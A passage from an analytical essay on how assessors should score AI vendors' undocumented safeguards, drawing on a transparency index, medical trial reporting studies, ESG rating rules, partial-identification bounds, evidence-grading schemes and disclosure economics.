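The agent missed information that the people had found on an average of 8 indicators per company (range 4 to 16). The people missed information that the agent had found on an average of 13 (range 8 to 17). The agent missed information on fewer indicators than the people did for five of the six companies, and the two tied for Alibaba at 16 indicators each.

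The agent and the people were good at finding different kinds of information. The agent added information on at most one indicator per company about the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, while the people added it on as many as eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because such information is usually in a few long documents that need close reading. The agent added information on 3 to 14 indicators per company about what happens after a model's release. This part of the index covers many of the safeguards a buyer would ask about, including data retention, bug bounties, incident reporting and oversight bodies. The people did worst on this part, probably because companies scatter the information over many short pages.

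The people's search missed 13 of 100 indicators, but the company had published nothing on many of the 100, so we can't conclude that the search's sensitivity was 87 percent. The share missed could be much higher among the indicators on which the company had published something. It could also be lower, because finding "more" sometimes meant adding detail to something the other search had already found. Comparing two searches also can't count the pages that both missed.

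Two searches can still give a usable estimate if the assessor also records what both found. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second. Suppose the people find 40 statements, the agent finds 45, and 30 are on both lists. The people found 30 of the agent's 45, which puts their search sensitivity at about 67 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because both searches tend to find the prominent pages and miss the obscure ones.

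More searching also produces more false leads. People mostly erred by missing things, but the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and recognizing this often took expert knowledge. An assessor who accepted everything the agent returned would wrongly mark fewer safeguards as absent but more as present.

Searches fail partly because vendors have no common vocabulary. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section titles across documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Usage information appeared under 97 of these titles and evaluation information under 52. A search for "intended use" will miss some of the pages that describe how a model is meant to be used.

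Mamirov and colleagues built an automated scorer that labels an item "Absent" when it finds no relevant information. Three language models vote on each label. This guards against one model misreading a page, but all three read the same search results, so the vote can't recover a page that the search missed. Human scorers who share a file of evidence have the same limitation. High agreement between them shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but is little evidence of how well the search finds relevant pages. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total, so an assessor could afford to run several differently worded searches for each item, which would probably help more than extra votes.

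### What the companies' replies corrected

After the first round of scoring, Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft results and gave them a week to begin responding. Many companies then discussed their results with the researchers at length by email and in meetings. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated information on 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.71 points, from about 31 to 40.69, and AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points. Nearly a quarter of the points in the published index were therefore added after the companies saw their drafts.

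This correction is large, but it doesn't show how many pages the researchers missed, because a company could gain a point by directing them to an old page, publishing something new, or explaining an answer they had misunderstood. A few scores also changed because the researchers made their criteria more consistent across companies. AI21 Labs was one of the seven companies that had written their own reports, so missed pages are unlikely to explain much of its gain.

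The difference matters when an assessor wants to use replies to improve the formula's inputs. An old page that the assessor missed is evidence of low search sensitivity and calls for a better search. A new page about an existing safeguard is evidence of a low documentation rate, and a better search would not have found it because it had not been published. A new page about a safeguard introduced last week is evidence of neither, because the safeguard did not exist when the assessor searched. The assessor could identify the first case by recording when each page first appeared, but would need to know when the safeguard began to tell the other two apart.

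Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping their commitment to protect model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, an improvement the researchers attribute to new disclosures that some companies made because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, and some may have added protections in the meantime. Still, it is hard to believe that several major developers left their most valuable asset unprotected until researchers asked about it. The documentation rate for this safeguard was probably very low in 2024, and an assessor who treated silence as absence would probably have been wrong about many of the 11.

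### Medical trials that left out their methods

Medicine has better evidence on this question because researchers have checked whether trials used safeguards that their published papers didn't mention. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. Good trials also use *allocation concealment*, so the staff who enroll patients cannot know which treatment the next patient will get. Otherwise they might steer healthier patients toward the treatment they favor. *Blinding* keeps patients, doctors or others from knowing who received what during the trial. Both are safeguards against bias, and authors often don't mention them in their papers.

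Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, examined all the completed late-stage trials that one American cancer research network, the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, had run since 1968. Three of the 59 trials had never been published. For the other 56, the researchers compared the protocols, which set out the planned methods, with 58 published papers, and the network's statistical office checked the data.

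Every trial had concealed allocation, but only 24 of the 58 papers (41 percent) reported it. The researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed in 44 trials (76 percent), but only nine papers (16 percent) mentioned it. Both the papers and the internal files covered patients who dropped out in 91 percent of cases. Documentation rates therefore varied widely between safeguards, even within a single organization with a single review process.

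These figures also test the formula against real data. If the nine papers that mentioned a sample-size calculation were all among the 44 cases that had one, then 35 of the 49 papers that didn't mention a calculation also had one. When a paper was silent, there was therefore a 71 percent chance that the researchers had done the calculation. For allocation concealment the chance was 100 percent, because every trial had it.

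In *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use...*, Devereaux, Choi and colleagues (2004) recorded what 105 trial papers reported and obtained answers from 98 authors about what they had actually done.

| Safeguard | Papers that did not report whether they used it | Silent trials whose authors said they had used it (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
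| Concealing the randomization | 55 percent | 96 percent (87 to 100) |
| Blinding patients | 26 percent | 20 percent (7 to 41) |
| Blinding health care providers | 64 percent | 65 percent (52 to 77) |
| Blinding data collectors | 84 percent | 65 percent (53 to 75) |
| Blinding those who judged the outcomes | 83 percent | 79 percent (69 to 87) |
| Blinding data analysts | 96 percent | 50 percent (40 to 60) |

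Silence about concealment gave almost no indication of whether it was done, while silence about blinding patients usually meant that the patients knew their treatment. A likely reason is that blinding patients takes visible effort, such as making dummy pills, and authors who do this tend to mention it. Hardly anyone mentions whether the data analysts were blind, so when a paper is silent on that point, they are as likely to have been blind as not. A single rule for all six safeguards would work badly for at least some of them.

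Both studies may overstate how often trials used safeguards they did not report. Devereaux and colleagues relied on authors to describe their own work, and authors may be reluctant to admit that they skipped a safeguard. Soares and colleagues used documents, but these came from an unusually careful organization whose trials had to pass review by the National Cancer Institute, and they warn that their sample may not be representative. Handoll (2004) made the same point in a letter, *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, noting that an established and motivated group is likely to run its trials well. Soares and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials, which checked papers against information from the lead investigators and concluded that faulty reporting did reflect faulty methods.

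A broader comparison of papers with protocols gave a less reassuring result. In *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published reports*, 96 trials had published reports that left concealment unclear. The protocols showed adequate concealment in only 15 of them (16 percent) and inadequate concealment in one, and were also unclear for the other 80. Under looser criteria, the protocols showed adequate concealment in 33 of 83 unclear trials (40 percent). An assessor who gains access to a vendor's internal files should be prepared to find that they, like the website, don't mention a safeguard, and that this omission needs interpreting too.

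### Why silent trials can still be worse on average

Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, asked whether trials with poor or unclear methods gave different results. They didn't try to find out what trials with unreported methods had done. Their sample was 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials of a treatment) in a database on pregnancy and childbirth.

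They measured effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in the treated and comparison groups. Relative to trials that reported adequate concealment, trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41 percent, and those with unclear concealment by 30 percent. A useless treatment could therefore seem to cut the odds of a bad outcome by almost a third in a trial whose report did not explain how allocation was concealed.

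This is compatible with Soares and Devereaux because the studies measured different things. Soares and Devereaux looked at how many silent trials had a particular safeguard, while Schulz compared the average result of silent trials with that of trials that reported the safeguard. Suppose that 70 of 100 silent trials concealed allocation properly. A reader who assumes that silent trials did not conceal it would be wrong about most of them. But the other 30 pull the group's average result away from that of the reporting trials, nearly all of which did conceal allocation.

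The two studies' numbers still differ considerably. If Schulz's unclear trials were a mixture of adequate and inadequate ones, about seven in ten would have to be inadequate to produce that much exaggeration. In Devereaux's study, researchers admitted failing to conceal the randomization in only 4 percent of silent trials. Part of the gap may come from flattering self-reports and part from the different samples. Another possible explanation is that researchers who don't describe how they concealed allocation are also careless about things that no paper reveals. Schulz and colleagues adjusted for other aspects of quality, but only for those they had measured.

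Later evidence points the same way, though less firmly. *Adequacy and reporting of allocation concealment*, a review of trials in four leading medical journals, found that the odds of a statistically significant result were 1.8 times as high with inadequate concealment as with adequate concealment. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 3.7, so the data are also consistent with no difference.

If AI vendors resemble researchers in this respect, a total score based on documentation could predict trouble fairly well even though many of its individual zeros are wrong. An insurer choosing which hundred vendors to inspect first might reasonably start with those that document the least. But a buyer who concludes from a blank that one of those vendors has no retention limit may well be mistaken.

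### How far the medical results apply to AI vendors

An assessor shouldn't put medicine's percentages into the formula for AI vendors. Concealing allocation was routine in the cancer network's trials, so the prior was very high, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old and nobody knows how common they are. The cancer network most resembles large vendors with compliance departments and regular outside audits, so its record is a poor guide to a startup with six employees.

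Researchers and vendors also have different reasons for silence. Journals limit the length of papers, and a researcher gains little by describing a routine method. A vendor's website has plenty of room, so silence about a safeguard that is harmless to reveal, such as a retention limit, may be stronger evidence of absence than a paper's silence about concealment was. Vendors have reason to keep misuse filters and some other safeguards secret, so the documentation rate for these could be lower than any in the medical studies.

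Evidence from medicine also suggests that silence can be inconclusive even when a reporting standard exists. Medical journals have had such a standard, CONSORT, since 1996, but the review of four leading journals found that more than 40 percent of trials still either used inadequate concealment or failed to describe it. Laws that require AI companies to publish certain information should raise documentation rates, but an assessor would need to check by how much before treating missing documentation as proof that a safeguard is absent.

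Here too, silence probably means different things for different safeguards. A vendor that lets users keep their conversations out of training data has good reason to explain the setting, because users need to find it. But limits on which employees can open customers' files work just as well if no customer ever hears of them, and a vendor may have had them for years without anyone thinking to put them on the website.

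## Turning missing items into scores, ranges and confidence grades

An assessor who has a good probability for every undocumented safeguard still has to combine many items into one rating. The rule for scoring undocumented items can change that rating more than anything the assessor found. In a hypothetical example, an assessor checks for ten equally weighted safeguards in an AI assistant that records meetings and writes the minutes.

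The vendor documents five of the ten safeguards: a second login step, encryption of stored recordings, a promise to train on recordings only with permission, a promise to tell customers about breaches within 72 hours, and a filter against misuse. A help page says that customers can't get a log of who has opened their files, which confirms that this safeguard is absent. The assessor finds nothing about the other four: a limit on how long the vendor keeps recordings, limits on which employees can open them, testing before each release, and protection against prompt injection.

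### Four scores for one product

| What the assessor does with the four undocumented items | Calculation | Score out of 100 | Score if the vendor deleted its admission about the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as absent (the zero rule) | 5 ÷ 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Leaves them out | 5 ÷ 6 | 83 | 100 |
| Fills each with a peer average of 0.6 | (5 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 10 | 74 | 80 |
| Fills each with a probability of 0.23 | (5 + 4 × 0.23) ÷ 10 | 59 | 62 |

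The score of 50 means the vendor has published something about 50% of the safeguards. It measures disclosure accurately, but it is the lowest estimate the evidence allows of the share of safeguards the product has. It favors vendors that publish a lot, including any that publish promises they don't keep.

The score of 83 means that the vendor has five of the six safeguards whose status is known. Leaving out the blanks amounts to assuming that the four undocumented safeguards exist at the same rate as those six. That would be reasonable if a vendor's silence about a safeguard were unrelated to whether it has one, but vendors seldom announce what they lack. This rule favors vendors that say little. A vendor that documented one safeguard and never mentioned the other nine would score 100.

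The score of 74 includes credit for what is usual among similar vendors, so it is too high for a vendor that is worse than its peers and too low for one that is better. It also doesn't reflect that the assessor looked for a statement from this vendor and found none, because the 60 percent is the share of all vendors that have the safeguard.

The peer average is also hard to calculate, because peers' documentation is incomplete too. In the earlier retention example, 600 of the 1,000 vendors had a limit and 480 documented it. If an assessor counted undocumented limits as absent, the average would be 0.48 and the meeting assistant would score 69. If 20 vendors admitted having no limit and the assessor averaged only the 500 whose status was public, the average would be 0.96 and the score 88.

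The score of 59 gives each of the four missing items a 23 percent chance of being in place, the chance calculated earlier that a silent vendor has a retention limit. If the inputs are right, this score is the best single guess at how many safeguards the product has. But using one probability for all four items is crude, because vendors announce some safeguards less often than others. If two of the items instead get 51 percent, the figure for a safeguard that few vendors announce, the score rises to 65. A reader also can't tell a 59 that includes guesses from a 59 based on complete evidence.

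### When the four silences have one cause

The true score can only be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and 59 is an average of those possibilities. Their probabilities depend on whether the four items are independent. If the vendor either hired a security manager who introduced all four safeguards, or never hired one and has none of them, the true score is either 90 or 50.

| True score | Chance if the four items are independent | Chance if all four exist or none does |
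|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 77% |
| 60 | 42% | 0% |
| 70 | 19% | 0% |
| 80 | 4% | 0% |
| 90 | 0.3% | 23% |

The average is 59 in both columns. If the items are independent, the true score is probably within ten points of that. If they share a single cause, the true score is either 50 or 90, so 59 is either 9 points too high or 31 too low. An assessor who wrongly treated the items as independent would consider a score of 90 extremely unlikely, when its chance was almost one in four.

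A shared cause can also affect what the vendor publishes rather than what it does. If the vendor announces 95 percent of its safeguards, an undocumented safeguard has the 7 percent chance of existing found earlier, and the meeting assistant's expected score would be 53. If the vendor announces only 10 percent, that chance rises to 57 percent and the expected score to 73. The five documented safeguards make the 10 percent figure unlikely for this vendor. However, the vendor may still describe its product features carefully and never write about its internal procedures, which would account for at least two of the four blanks.

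### The lowest and highest possible scores

The assessor can calculate the meeting assistant's score range, 50 to 90, without guessing. The economist Charles Manski developed this method for handling missing data, and statisticians call the results Manski bounds. If the assessor knows the status of a share *k* of the items, and a share *y* of those exist, the true score lies between *ky* and *ky* + (1 − *k*). For the meeting assistant, *k* is 0.6 and *y* is 5/6, which gives 0.5 and 0.9. The width of the range always equals the share of undocumented items.

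Ranges show which comparisons the evidence supports. A rival product with seven documented safeguards and three confirmed absences scores exactly 70. The meeting assistant scores 50 under the zero rule and 83 if the blanks are left out, so the ranking depends on the rule. Since 70 falls inside the meeting assistant's range of 50 to 90, the public evidence doesn't show which product has more safeguards. It does show that the meeting assistant has more than a product with four documented safeguards and six confirmed absences, because that product's score of 40 is below the meeting assistant's lowest possible score.

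Ranges are often too wide to be useful. A vendor whose website has only a price list, for example, gets 0 to 100. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski accepts that analysts will want to narrow such ranges by adding assumptions, but warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. An assessor can start with a weak assumption, such as that vendors with a safeguard are no more likely to stay silent about it than vendors without it. The chance that a silent vendor has the safeguard is then at most 60 percent, the figure for vendors in general, so the meeting assistant's expected score must be between 50 and 74. The assumption could fail for a safeguard that careful vendors keep secret and careless ones falsely advertise.

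The bottom of the range also depends on an assumption, which is that the vendor's five public statements are true.

### What sustainability and digital-rights raters do with blanks

Companies that rate other firms' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records have used most of these options. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) applies the zero rule in both of its sets of ESG scores. In the older set, yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a water-efficiency policy, get a 0 by default when LSEG finds no information or only partial information in the company's public disclosures (LSEG, 2026). The one exception is that a company gets a 1 if it does not mention operations in any of a list of "critical countries", because LSEG assumes it has none there.

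LSEG then converts results into percentile ranks, which reduces the penalty of scoring silence as zero when many companies are silent. A company's rank is the number of peers with a worse value, plus half the number with the same value (including itself), divided by the number with any value. On a single yes-or-no item, a silent company gets 0.35 if 70 of 100 companies are silent and 0.05 if only ten are. The lower score in the second case makes some sense, because silence is better evidence of absence when nearly every other company has published.

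For its newer set of around 220 indicators, LSEG (2026) likewise gives no point "if metric not met or no data disclosed". On its overall scale of 0 to 5, the label for 0 is "Not engaging". The longer description is more careful and refers to a company that provides little or no information and shows "no observable evidence" of relevant practices. A reader who sees only the label will take it as a statement about what the company does.

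According to FF News, Refinitiv, the data company that produced the older scores before LSEG took them over, used to give 0.5 for an unreported metric and called this the benefit of the doubt. It switched to zero because it thought the 0.5 might discourage companies from reporting. The switch would have lowered the meeting assistant's score from 70 to 50, even though the product and what people knew about it stayed the same.

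MSCI, another large ratings company, sells estimates alongside its main ESG ratings. It bases its Indicative ESG Scores on the scores of companies similar in sector, location and size, and on the level of risk management it would expect from them (MSCI, 2025). This is the peer-average option, and MSCI at least warns readers by calling the scores "indicative". Clarity AI goes further and estimates missing data with machine-learning models that use more than 300 company features, which helps it cover over 37,000 entities. Neither method can detect an unusually careful company that looks ordinary from outside.

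When ISS STOXX has no company information on an indicator, it makes an assumption if it reasonably can, and otherwise gives the lowest grade, a D-.

CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data through a questionnaire, used to give an F to companies that didn't answer. Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022) reported that more than 29,500 companies had received an F, either for not responding or for providing too little information. For 2026, CDP marks such companies "Did not disclose" instead of giving them a grade. This label is more accurate, because an F looks like a verdict on a company's pollution, and CDP says its letter grades reflect the quality and maturity of disclosure, not absolute environmental performance. The new label can still mislead, because CDP normally scores only the questionnaire. A company with a detailed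 sustainability report on its own website can still be marked "Did not disclose".

Ranking Digital Rights, which rates technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression, scores missing disclosures as zero but records the reason. Its *Methods & Standards* distinguishes "No disclosure found" from "No", which is used when a company has published something on the subject but doesn't give users the information the question asks for. Both get 0 points, a partial disclosure gets 50 and a full one 100, and items that don't apply are left out of the average. Researchers read policies in the language of the company's market, and a second team checks their work. Companies can respond to draft results, but only a public document can change a score.

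Because Ranking Digital Rights mainly measures disclosure, the zero is fair, and anyone who opens the data can find the reason for it. Ranking Digital Rights also used the same indicators and research methods in 2025 as in 2022. Its *Score changes since 2022* (2025) reports that ten of 13 companies made progress, so these gains are unlikely to come from a new rule for scoring blanks, as Refinitiv's changes partly did.

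### Why large companies tend to score higher

A rating that rewards published documents will tend to favor companies that have the resources to write them. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) tested this on the Thomson Reuters ratings, the predecessors of Refinitiv's and LSEG's older scores. Companies scored higher if they were larger, had more resources for reporting, or had more data available. The paper concluded that this way of measuring sustainability gives large companies an advantage without providing the information investors want. *Size bias in Refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) found that the size effect persisted after Refinitiv revised its method.

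LSEG says its older scores have "minimal company size and transparency biases". The claim about transparency is hard to accept, because LSEG says in the same document that a company will lose marks if its data are not public. LSEG adjusts for size when it counts scandals, because journalists write more about big companies. That adjustment helps large companies, but not a small one with good practices and no sustainability department.

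A change in another rater's rules shows that private companies depend most on unpublished information. Sustainalytics' *Improving Transparency for Investors* explains the company's decision to stop accepting nonpublic evidence for its ESG risk ratings. Only about 1 percent of its 8,000 indicators had relied on such evidence, and for three-quarters of the companies it tested, the average change in score was less than 2 points. The average change was about 4.3 points for private companies, which include most AI startups and usually have fewer legal duties to publish information.

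None of this proves that large companies' scores are too high. A company with thousands of employees is more likely to have full-time security staff, outside auditors and customers who insist on seeing the auditors' reports. These lead a company to adopt safeguards as well as document them. Size could therefore be a reasonable predictor of quality, even if large companies score higher partly because they document more.

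A single total can't show whether a low-scoring vendor has fewer safeguards or just documents fewer of them. Suppose a small vendor and a large one each have eight of ten safeguards, but the small one documents four and the large one seven. Counting undocumented safeguards as zero gives them 40 and 70, the same scores they would get if they had only four and seven. Assessors could compare small and large vendors on safeguards that an outsider can test without documentation, such as whether the product offers a second login step. If small vendors do as badly on those tests as they do on documentation, missing documents don't fully explain the gap.

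### A 2026 ranking of 500 AI companies

The same pattern appears among AI vendors. In 2026, Cybernews, a cybersecurity news and research outlet, ranked 500 AI companies from 36 countries on security, data privacy, organizational transparency and public perception. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, companies with up to ten employees averaged 56 out of 100, and those with more than 5,000 averaged 82. A company needs 75 to earn the title of "AI Trustworthiness Leader".

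The average security score was 32 out of 100, far below the averages for privacy (70), public perception (71) and organizational transparency (90). Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* attributes the 90 largely to basic corporate information being public anyway, and notes that the method relies on publicly available information. Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* reports Cybernews's warning that the method can't verify what companies actually do. The 32 is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could break into these companies' systems.

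The privacy results are easier to interpret because Cybernews reported silence and vagueness separately.

| Subject | Policy doesn't mention it | Policy is vague | Policy is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| How long the company keeps data | 9% | 56% | 35% |

Electronic Specifier describes the 42 and 21 percent as shares "within that group" of companies that were unclear about training. But they must be shares of all 500 companies, since they add up to the 63 percent that were unclear.

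Few companies say nothing about how long they keep data, but most use wording too vague to establish a deadline, such as "as long as necessary". A customer who wants to know when a recording will be deleted learns about as little from that promise as from no statement at all. LSEG's rule for partial information would give such wording no credit, while Ranking Digital Rights could give it half marks.

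The figures are even weaker evidence of how many companies have a retention limit. Even if all the companies with clear policies have one, Manski's bounds put the share between 35 and 100 percent. The 42 percent that don't mention training may also include companies that address it outside the privacy policies Cybernews read, such as in their terms of service or next to the switch that turns training off.

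Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train on Your Data* also reports that larger companies had clearer privacy policies, and describes this as consistent with the greater pressure they face from regulators and business customers. This supports the view that paperwork explains at least part of the gap in scores. The same pressure may also improve how these companies handle data, but the ranking can't show by how much.

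The results also depend on what a rater asks for. Cybernews put Lovable among its ten most trustworthy companies, although in 2025 Cloudflare had given Lovable no credit for a security page that Cloudflare considered incomplete. Lovable may have published more since then. Cybernews also combines results on four subjects, so a good result on one can offset a poor result on another.

### Grading the evidence separately

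Medicine and intelligence analysis both have ways to report a conclusion separately from the quality of its evidence. In medicine, the most widely used is GRADE, which Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2008. A panel estimates how well a treatment works, then rates its certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating starts at high for evidence from randomized trials and at low for evidence from observational studies.

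The panel can then lower the rating for five reasons, each with a close equivalent for AI vendors. The first is risk of bias, which is considerable when a vendor writes all the evidence about itself. The second is indirectness, as when a vendor tested the underlying model but not the agent it sells. The third is inconsistency, as when a privacy policy and a help page give different retention periods. The fourth is imprecision, as when a tester made only a few attempts. The fifth is that researchers may have published only their favorable results, and vendors can do the same with security tests.

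Sterne, Savović and colleagues published *RoB 2* in 2019 as a new version of the tool for assessing trials from Cochrane, which is best known for systematic reviews of medical research. Reviewers answer questions about a trial with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". They should choose "no information" only when the paper lacks the details and a guess would be unreasonable. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for regulators, a reviewer may answer "probably yes" when asked whether allocation was concealed, even if the paper doesn't explain how.

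When the reviewer does answer "no information" about concealment, the tool normally rates that part of the trial as "some concerns". A "high risk" rating normally requires some sign of a problem, such as suspicious differences between the groups at the start. If an assessor applied the tool's allowance for experienced trials units to AI, well-known vendors would get the benefit of the doubt more often than unknown ones, which would be another way for a vendor's size to raise its score.

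American intelligence agencies separate likelihood from confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns probability ranges to terms such as "unlikely" (20 to 45 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). Confidence concerns the basis for the judgment, including the quality and quantity of the sources. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

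The difference between likelihood and confidence matters for an undocumented safeguard. An assessor who guesses at the documentation rate may conclude that a vendor that doesn't mention a retention limit has a 23 percent chance of having one. Another may audit several hundred such vendors and find that 23 percent have one. Both would write "unlikely", but the second should be much more confident. Cloudflare's "confidence" score combines likelihood and confidence.

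### A scale for AI safeguards

An assessor could adapt these ideas into a five-letter confidence grade for each item.

| Grade | Evidence that the safeguard exists or doesn't |
|---|---|
| A | Someone independent of the vendor tested the safeguard on this product and published the method and result |
| B | An outside auditor examined it, and the public can see that the audit covered it |
| C | The vendor makes a specific statement about this product that could turn out to be false |
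| D | The vendor makes a general or vague statement |
| E | The assessor found nothing and can only estimate |

The grades also apply to evidence that a safeguard is absent. The help page that says the meeting assistant has no access log is grade C evidence that the log doesn't exist. An assessor should lower a grade by one letter if the evidence is old, covers a different account tier or conflicts with another page. An assessor should count a promise once, even if ten pages repeat it.

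For example, the vendor's promise to train on recordings only with permission earns a C because the current privacy policy states it plainly and applies it to every account. Customers can't see what goes into a training run, so an assessor can rarely raise the grade to an A. The assessor might put the chance that the promise is true at 85 percent, because a false promise would invite lawsuits, and report it as "very likely, grade C". If the policy covered only business accounts and the assessor was rating the free one, the grade would fall to D and the likelihood should fall too.

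The retention limit gets an E. Its 23 percent chance counts as "unlikely" under the directive. But that figure depends on how much the vendor usually announces, and the rates used earlier gave results from 7 to 57 percent. The assessor should publish that range next to the grade, because 57 percent would count as "likely".

Averaging the letters into a grade for the whole product would hide the differences again, so the assessor can instead count safeguards by the evidence behind them. Suppose the assessor switched on the second login step in a test account (grade A) and found an auditor's report that covers encryption (grade B), while only the vendor's statements support the other three documented safeguards. The product then scores 20 on outside evidence, 50 if the vendor's statements are true, and at most 90. The assessor can report all three scores on one line without guessing whether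 the undocumented safeguards exist.

### Whether readers notice the second mark

A common objection to confidence grades is that buyers will look only at the score. Some raters expect buyers to consider both. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is adding a confidence index to RiskRubric, its AI risk rating, which it expects will help users understand how much evidence supports a score.

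Leaving out a confidence grade may lead readers to assume that the evidence is good. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, showed more than 2,000 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective, though the effects were small, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. People told nothing about the evidence's quality responded much like those told it was high.

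Professionals also seem able to use such information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, found that national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions differently depending on how reliable the evidence was, how widely reasonable opinions varied and how much new information might change the estimate. But participants in both studies considered one question at a time, whereas a purchasing officer who sorts fifty products by score may never look at the ranges or confidence grades.

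Automated rules won't use it either unless someone designs them to. A customer who blocks every application that scores below 60 would block the meeting assistant at 50 or 59 and allow it at 74 or 83. An assessor who expects automated use should provide the lowest score, the highest score and the share of undocumented items as separate fields, so customers can set a rule for each.

An assessor could also refuse to give a total when too much is missing, as CDP does. If the limit were 30 percent undocumented, the meeting assistant would appear as "5 shown, 1 absent, 4 unknown", with no single score to quote. But a vendor with bad results could then avoid a low score by deleting a few pages of documentation.

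## Why vendors stay silent, and how scoring changes what they publish

How much an assessor can learn from silence depends on how readily vendors publish what they have, which may in turn depend on how assessors score silence. A vendor that loses points for missing documentation has a reason to publish it, while one that expects the benefit of the doubt may prefer to stay silent.

### Four vendors and a chain of disclosures

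The standard argument for reading silence as bad news is that buyers should expect whatever a seller withholds to be unfavorable. It comes from two 1981 economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose four vendors have nine, six, three and no working safeguards. Readers know these four numbers but not which vendor has which, and any vendor can prove its own number for free. If all four stay silent, a reader's best guess about each is the average, 4.5. The vendors with nine and six both have more than that, so they publish. The two still silent now average 1.5, so the vendor with three publishes as well. Only the vendor with none stays silent, and readers correctly conclude that it has none. Economists call this *unraveling*.

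If vendors behaved like this, the zero rule would be accurate. But publishing usually has drawbacks, such as taking up a lawyer's time or giving away an advantage over a rival. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that even a modest drawback can stop the unraveling partway.

Suppose publishing costs a vendor as much as it would gain from being credited with two more safeguards. The vendor with nine still publishes, because its net of 9 − 2 = 7 is more than the 4.5 it would be credited with if it stayed silent. The other three average 3, so the vendor with six also publishes, for a net of 4. The last two average 1.5, and the vendor with three would net only 1 by publishing, so it stays silent. Readers then credit both silent vendors with 1.5 safeguards, which is too few for the vendor with three and too many for the vendor with none.

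Under the zero rule, the same vendor would choose between a net 1 for publishing and 0 for silence, so it would publish. Zero is too low an estimate for the two vendors that were silent before, which averaged 1.5. But the rule leads one of them to publish, and zero is then the right score for the other. The vendor with three is worse off, because it now nets 1, where silence used to give it 1.5.

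The table shows which vendors stay silent under this and two other rules, if all four start out silent.

| Cost of publishing | Silence scores zero | Silence scores the average of those still silent | Silence scores the average of all four (4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor with 0 | The vendor with 0 | The vendors with 3 and 0 |
| 2 | The vendor with 0 | The vendors with 3 and 0 | The vendors with 6, 3 and 0 |
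| 4 | The vendors with 3 and 0 | The vendors with 6, 3 and 0 | The vendors with 6, 3 and 0 |

The last column is the peer average, which some sustainability raters use to fill blanks. It discourages publication because any vendor below the average does better by saying nothing, even when publishing is free. Refinitiv stopped giving half a point for unreported metrics because it might discourage reporting, and this reasoning therefore makes sense in theory.

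The zero rule doesn't persuade every vendor to publish. If the burden of publishing equals 4 points, the vendor with six safeguards publishes but the vendor with three doesn't, because 3 − 4 is less than 0. The vendor with three stays silent and scores the same as a vendor with none. So the case for the zero rule as an incentive is strongest where publishing is least burdensome. The rule also works only if vendors know they are being rated and care about the result. When Staufer and colleagues sent 30 agent developers their entries, only four offered substantive comments, so a harsher rule might have lowered scores without leading developers to publish much more.

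### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling depends on three assumptions, and each is doubtful for AI vendors.

Readers must be able to check vendors' claims. If the vendor with no safeguards could claim nine safeguards at no risk, every vendor would claim nine, and readers would learn nothing from the claims. When buyers can't easily test a claim, such as a promise to delete old files, a contract can partly replace the test. A vendor that owes compensation if it keeps files beyond 30 days has reason not to promise deletion falsely.

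Unraveling also depends on vendors knowing what safeguards they have. In 1985 another accounting researcher, Ronald Dye, showed that it can fail even when disclosure is free, if some companies have no information to disclose and outsiders can't tell which ones. Suppose there are eight vendors, two with each number of safeguards, and one of each pair has never checked its own number. The four that haven't checked must stay silent, and their average is 4.5. If the informed vendors with three safeguards and with none also stay silent, the average of all six silent vendors is 3.5, so the informed vendor with three does better by staying silent than by publishing.

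This kind of ignorance is plausible in AI, where a company may build its product on another company's model and store its data on a third company's servers. It may not know how long either supplier keeps customers' prompts. The transparency index gives credit for naming whoever holds the missing information, which lets a company that really doesn't know distinguish itself from one that is hiding something. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack customer data on how people use their models. But outsiders can't easily check a claim of ignorance either.

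Finally, readers must notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. This is the assumption that researchers have tested most directly.

### How people respond to silence

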